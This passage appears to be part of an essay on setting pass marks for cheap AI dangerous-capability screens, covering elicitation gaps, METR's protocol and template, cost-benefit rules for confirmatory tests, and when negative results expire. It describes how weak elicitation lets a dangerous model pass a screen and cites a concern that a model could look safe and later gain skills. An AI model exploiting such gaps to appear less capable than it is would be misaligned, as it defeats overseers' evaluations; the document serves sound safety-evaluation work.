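Suppose a safety policy sets the danger level at 50% of tasks under strong elicitation. The developer has tested several earlier models with both the weak screen and strong elicitation, and the largest gap between the two scores was 25 percentage points. It expects scores to rise by five points before the next round of testing. The pass mark on the weak screen is therefore 50 − 25 − 5 = 20%.

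This works if no model has a gap above 25 points. A model at the danger level scores at least 25% and goes on to the confirmatory test. A model that scores just under 20% could solve at most 45% of the tasks with strong elicitation today, and 50% by the next test. The same method would have caught the model in the original example, which solved 18 of 50 tasks. With a danger level of 30 tasks and a known gap of 17, the pass mark would have been 13 tasks, even before allowing for growth.

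The method fails when a newer model has a larger gap than any of the older ones:

| Model | Score on the screen | Elicitation gap | Score under strong elicitation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, at the danger level | 25% | 25 points | 50% | Escalation |
| Newer model, at the danger level | 15% | 35 points | 50% | Testing stops |
| Newer model, above the danger level | 19% | 35 points | 54% | Testing stops |

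The five-point allowance for growth doesn't solve the problem for the newer models, because a developer that uses it to cover a larger gap has none left for growth.

Published measurements suggest that a safety margin based on one set of tasks can be too small for another. METR ran its experiments with GPT-4 partly to find out how large a safety margin should be. Its scaffolds added only eight points, and scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. A developer who relied on those findings would have allowed eight points for better scaffolds and nothing for longer runs. More recently, AISI reported that the latest models scored even higher on its hacking tasks with budgets above 100 million tokens, 200 times METR's limit. METR's tasks were easier and mostly unrelated to hacking, which probably explains part of the difference. A developer should therefore measure how much better scaffolds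 and longer runs raise scores on the same tasks that it uses in the screen.

The necessary margin also depends on the model's stage of training. On METR's tasks, a developer who screened the raw version of GPT-4 would have needed a 33-point margin to cover the gains from OpenAI's further training and METR's scaffolds.

Even without a trend, the largest gap in a small sample is a poor guide to the next one. If the developer has measured four models and the new one is no different in kind, there is a one-in-five chance that its gap will be the largest so far. With nine measured models, the chance is one in ten. The chance is higher if gaps grow from one generation to the next.

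The growth term is just as uncertain. When the score is a time horizon, the developer divides by the expected growth instead of subtracting it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the official British estimate of how long the best models' hacking horizon took to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI then found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed this trend too, and couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

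Suppose the danger level is a 12-hour horizon, the screen understates horizons by a factor of up to four, and the developer tests every six months. With the November estimate, horizons grow by a factor of 1.7 between tests, so the pass mark is about 1 hour 47 minutes. With the February estimate, they grow by a factor of 2.4, so the pass mark is 1 hour 14 minutes. A developer who kept using the November figure could have cleared models that needed further testing.

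### METR's protocol and template

METR's example protocol for testing whether a model could cause harm on its own makes a similar adjustment. Testers measure a score, adjust it for any further training and elicitation that the model may receive, and compare the result with thresholds. METR sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the level below. Adding up the average success rates at all the levels gives L, and the model's horizon in hours is:

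H = 4^L / 60

METR wasn't ready to recommend general thresholds, but it offered one very conservative figure. It thought a substantial risk of catastrophe (more than 0.1%) was unlikely if H was below one hour, even if the developer later scaled the model up by a factor of four.

Weak elicitation could still produce a false pass. One of METR's illustrative models succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels, and on none at higher levels. The rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If a poor scaffold lowered the third and fourth rates by 20 points each, the sum would be 2.94 and the horizon 59 minutes. METR meant the one-hour figure for testers who follow the whole protocol, including its elicitation guidelines, so a cheap screen needs a further margin to use it.

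METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blank policy template for developers whose models are well behind the best, uses low thresholds on cheap benchmarks. A model avoids the fuller evaluation only if it scores below the threshold on every benchmark and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Because a single score at or above the threshold triggers the fuller evaluation, the developer has several chances to catch a dangerous model, although a fault in the set-up could lower all the scores together.

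The template calls for marks on the hazard benchmarks that are significantly below the scores of both human experts and the reference models, but METR left the marks blank and printed only scores for comparison. On the biology benchmark BioLP-Bench, for example, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. A developer might reasonably fill in 10%, but the template doesn't explain how to set a mark from a measured elicitation gap. Its example of a reference point is the best models of early 2024, and models from many developers well behind the frontier would now exceed marks based on those.

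### Stopping when more effort adds little

Testers can also improve the prompts, tools and training until the score stops rising, then treat the final score as close to what the model can do instead of estimating a gap.

METR's protocol says that if a team at an AI developer can't get much more out of a model in a month, that is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. METR cautions that the team may have missed a simple trick through bad luck, and that general progress with AI agents may later make a difficult improvement easy. It chose a limit of one month and $2 million because it thought developers could bear the delay and expense. Ten such evaluations a year would cost up to $20 million.

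If a team spends a month trying many different methods and none works, that is much better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a flat curve of score against tokens. The scaffold limits which strategies the model can use. Without a debugger, for instance, it can't step through a program to see where it crashes, however many tokens it has. Extra tokens let the model go further with the strategies it has, and the curve flattens when those are exhausted, even if a new tool could make others possible.

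*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws in the original set-up of Meta's security tests. With Google's Naptime framework, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Testers who kept the original set-up and only added tokens might have seen results stay near 5% and concluded that the model could do no better.

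But a different scaffold often makes no difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared its default scaffolds with the specialised coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. One of METR's scaffolds is a version of ReAct, and the other consults a second model instance for advice before each action. Neither company's tool seemed to outperform METR's defaults at measuring the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

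METR had spent years working on its scaffolds, so this comparison was between good ones. A flat curve is fairly convincing if several well-built alternatives have failed to beat the scaffold that produced it, but not if the testers have tried only one scaffold.

The closer a model's score is to the danger level, the flatter the curve must be before testing can stop. Suppose three rounds of work raise the score from 20% to 28%, then 32%, then 34%. If the gains keep halving, the score will level off near 36%. A modest new idea for improving elicitation would leave the model below a danger level of 50%, but could push it past one of 38%. Neither margin would cover a jump as large as Naptime's, so the testers also have to judge how likely such a jump is for a model that already knows how to use tools.

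METR's guidelines require testers to declare that their safety margin is large enough to cover the gains from further elicitation, training and time. Ideally, someone later measures the model's actual performance and compares it with the projection. If developers published these comparisons, they would gradually build the record of elicitation gaps needed to set a weak screen's pass mark.

### When the expensive test is worth its cost

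None of these rules settles how much remaining risk is acceptable. One way to decide is to compare the expected loss from stopping with the price of going on. A developer can skip the confirmatory test only if:

P(dangerous after a low score) × loss the test would avert < cost of the test

A confirmatory test averts only part of the harm that a dangerous model could do. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards has a 25% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the test detects the danger 80% of the time, and the resulting safeguards prevent half of the damage. The test then averts an expected loss of $1 billion × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = $100 million for each dangerous model tested.

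If the test costs $200,000, the developer can skip it only when the probability that the model is dangerous is below 0.2%. With a 10% prior and a specificity of 95%, the screen needs a sensitivity of 98.3% to get the probability that low. All of these inputs are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them:

| Loss averted | Cost of the test | Highest acceptable probability | Sensitivity needed, 1% prior | Sensitivity needed, 10% prior | Sensitivity needed, 50% prior |
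|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 million | 2% | No screen needed | 82.6% | 98.1% |
| $100 million | $200,000 | 0.2% | 81.2% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| $1 billion | $200,000 | 0.02% | 98.1% | 99.8% | 99.98% |

A sensitivity of 98.3% is far beyond what anyone could currently demonstrate. To claim it with 95% confidence, a developer would have to show that the screen catches all of 174 independent positive controls. A 10% chance of a shared fault would also rule out a sensitivity that high. With inputs like these, a developer that thinks its new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous should run the test rather than rely on the screen. The screen is more useful when the prior probability of danger is already low.

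The calculation also depends on whose losses count. The developer pays for the test, but other people would suffer most of the damage. If the developer expected to bear only $5 million of the $100 million, it would accept a 4% chance that the model was dangerous. At a 10% prior, a sensitivity of 64.4% would then seem sufficient to the developer, even though the screen would miss more than a third of dangerous models. This is a good reason for a regulator or an outside evaluator to set the acceptable probability.

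People who object to putting a price on catastrophe can set a limit on its probability instead. METR's protocol gives the example of a developer keeping its lifetime risk of causing a catastrophe below 1%, which could mean less than 0.1% from the next few increases in scale. METR doesn't endorse this limit and notes that it allows far more risk than most industries tolerate. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 0.1% limit would allow a 1% chance that the model was dangerous. With a 10% prior, meeting that limit requires the 91.4% sensitivity calculated earlier, which is still hard to demonstrate.

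### Objections

A stronger screen costs more, but the cheapest improvements, longer runs and more attempts, cost only thousands of dollars, and much of the work on a scaffold carries over to the next model. Spending on the screen still has a limit, because a better screen can't be worth more than the confirmatory tests it saves. If the confirmatory test costs $200,000, a developer has no reason to spend $2 million on elicitation first.

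A developer can also test in stages, running the cheap version on every model and the longer version only on models that the cheap one doesn't clear. METR's protocol allows a similar saving by letting testers cut short the hardest tasks if a model is obviously unlikely to succeed, though a model may look that way only because the set-up is poor. METR would also like cheaper evaluations whose results have an approximately known relationship to those of the full ones, so that developers could reserve the full evaluations for the highest-stakes decisions. A screen with a well-measured elicitation gap would meet that description.

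A low pass mark may send nearly every model on to the expensive test, but this can be worth paying for when a large loss is at stake. In the earlier table of 100 invented models, the screen gave eight false positives and missed six dangerous models. Suppose a much lower pass mark catches five of those six but raises the false positives to 40. The developer then pays for 37 more confirmatory tests, which cost $7.4 million in total, and averts an expected loss of $500 million. At those prices, catching one more dangerous model justifies up to 500 extra tests.

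If the developer can't run that many tests, a better screen will reduce the number needed. The false positives arise mainly because the gap between screening score and score under strong elicitation differs from model to model. If the gap were exactly 25 points for every model, the developer could lower the screening threshold by 25 points without adding false positives. But the margin has to cover the largest gap, so the screen also flags harmless models whose gaps are small.

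A harmless model that can solve 30% of the tasks under strong elicitation and has a gap of only eight points scores 22% on the screen. The pass mark is 20%, so the model goes on to the confirmatory test. If a better scaffold reduces the largest gap to 10 points, the pass mark rises to 50 − 10 − 5 = 35%. This model could not score that high even with perfect elicitation, so testing stops.

Barnett and Thiergart raise the most serious objection, that no amount of elicitation puts a limit on what users will discover. Their paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* treats test results only as lower bounds, partly because a model could narrowly fail every component of a dangerous task, look safe, and then learn the missing skills from information it receives while working.

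A developer worried about misuse only needs to outdo the people who might misuse the model, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may be possible in principle. The cost calculation requires only a low probability, not certainty, and repeated failures by capable testers can support that. Their objection, which taken literally would mean that no developer could ever stop testing, is much stronger when the developer has released the weights or fears what the model might do on its own.

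*Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart, proposes that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and justify each one to outside experts. If the experts find the justification inadequate, development should not continue. A developer that reported a screening score of 18 out of 50 would therefore have to explain why its model wouldn't have scored 35 with a better scaffold. The proposal doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough, so the experts would still need a standard like the ones above.

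**Public work on elicitation makes AI more capable.** A scaffold that reveals a dangerous ability may also make the model a better product, and anyone can copy a published scaffold. On this view, evaluators give false reassurance if they elicit weakly, but if they elicit well and publish their methods, they help attackers and speed up the race between developers.

The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. METR's scaffolds added much less to GPT-4 than OpenAI's own training did, which suggests that evaluators' work doesn't advance the frontier much. Naptime is a counterexample, at least for one kind of task. Evaluators can publish the size of an elicitation gap without publishing the scaffold or fine-tuned model that revealed it, and other developers need only the size to set their pass marks. The AI Security Institute wants common tools and shared practices, but also places to exchange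 them responsibly. If the methods stay secret, though, outsiders can't reproduce the gap to check it.

### When a negative result expires

Even a well-founded negative result applies only to the model, elicitation methods and kind of access tested. Once a developer has started running the full evaluation, METR's template calls for repeating it after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months, much the same schedule as in Anthropic's former policy.

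A six-month interval between tests gives less protection as progress speeds up. If time horizons double every eight months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. If they double every 4.7 months, they grow that much in three and a half months, so a developer would have to test nearly twice as often for the same protection.

Some changes should end a negative result at once:

| Change | What the developer should repeat |
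|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a scaffold that clearly beats the one in the screen | The screen, using the new scaffold, on every model still in use |
| Customers gain the ability to fine-tune the model | The screen, after fine-tuning on the dangerous kind of work |
| The developer updates the model or gives it new tools | The screen, and the confirmatory test if the score has risen more than expected |
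| Somebody steals the weights | The confirmatory test, assuming an attacker who can retrain the model |

An updated model doesn't always need a full new evaluation. METR had found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5-Thinking was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models replicating on their own. It extended that finding to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it judged to have no risk-critical changes in architecture, training incentives or access. METR also measured the new model's time horizon. The estimate was 162 minutes, in line with the trend, but the plausible range ran from 75 to 350 minutes. A measurement that imprecise can reveal a large jump between versions but could easily miss a moderate one.

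Goemans and colleagues want a safety case to include a procedure for revising it when circumstances change and another for taking the model offline quickly if the case's argument fails. They acknowledge that harm may spread faster than a developer can respond and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

A developer can't take a model offline after releasing its weights, so retesting can only warn people. The allowance for growth therefore has to cover the whole time people are likely to use the weights, not just the months until the next test. Suppose better elicitation alone adds five points every six months, and people will use the weights for three years. The allowance is then 30 points instead of five, and the pass mark is 50 − 25 − 30 = −5%. Even a score of zero on that screen would be too high to justify releasing the weights.
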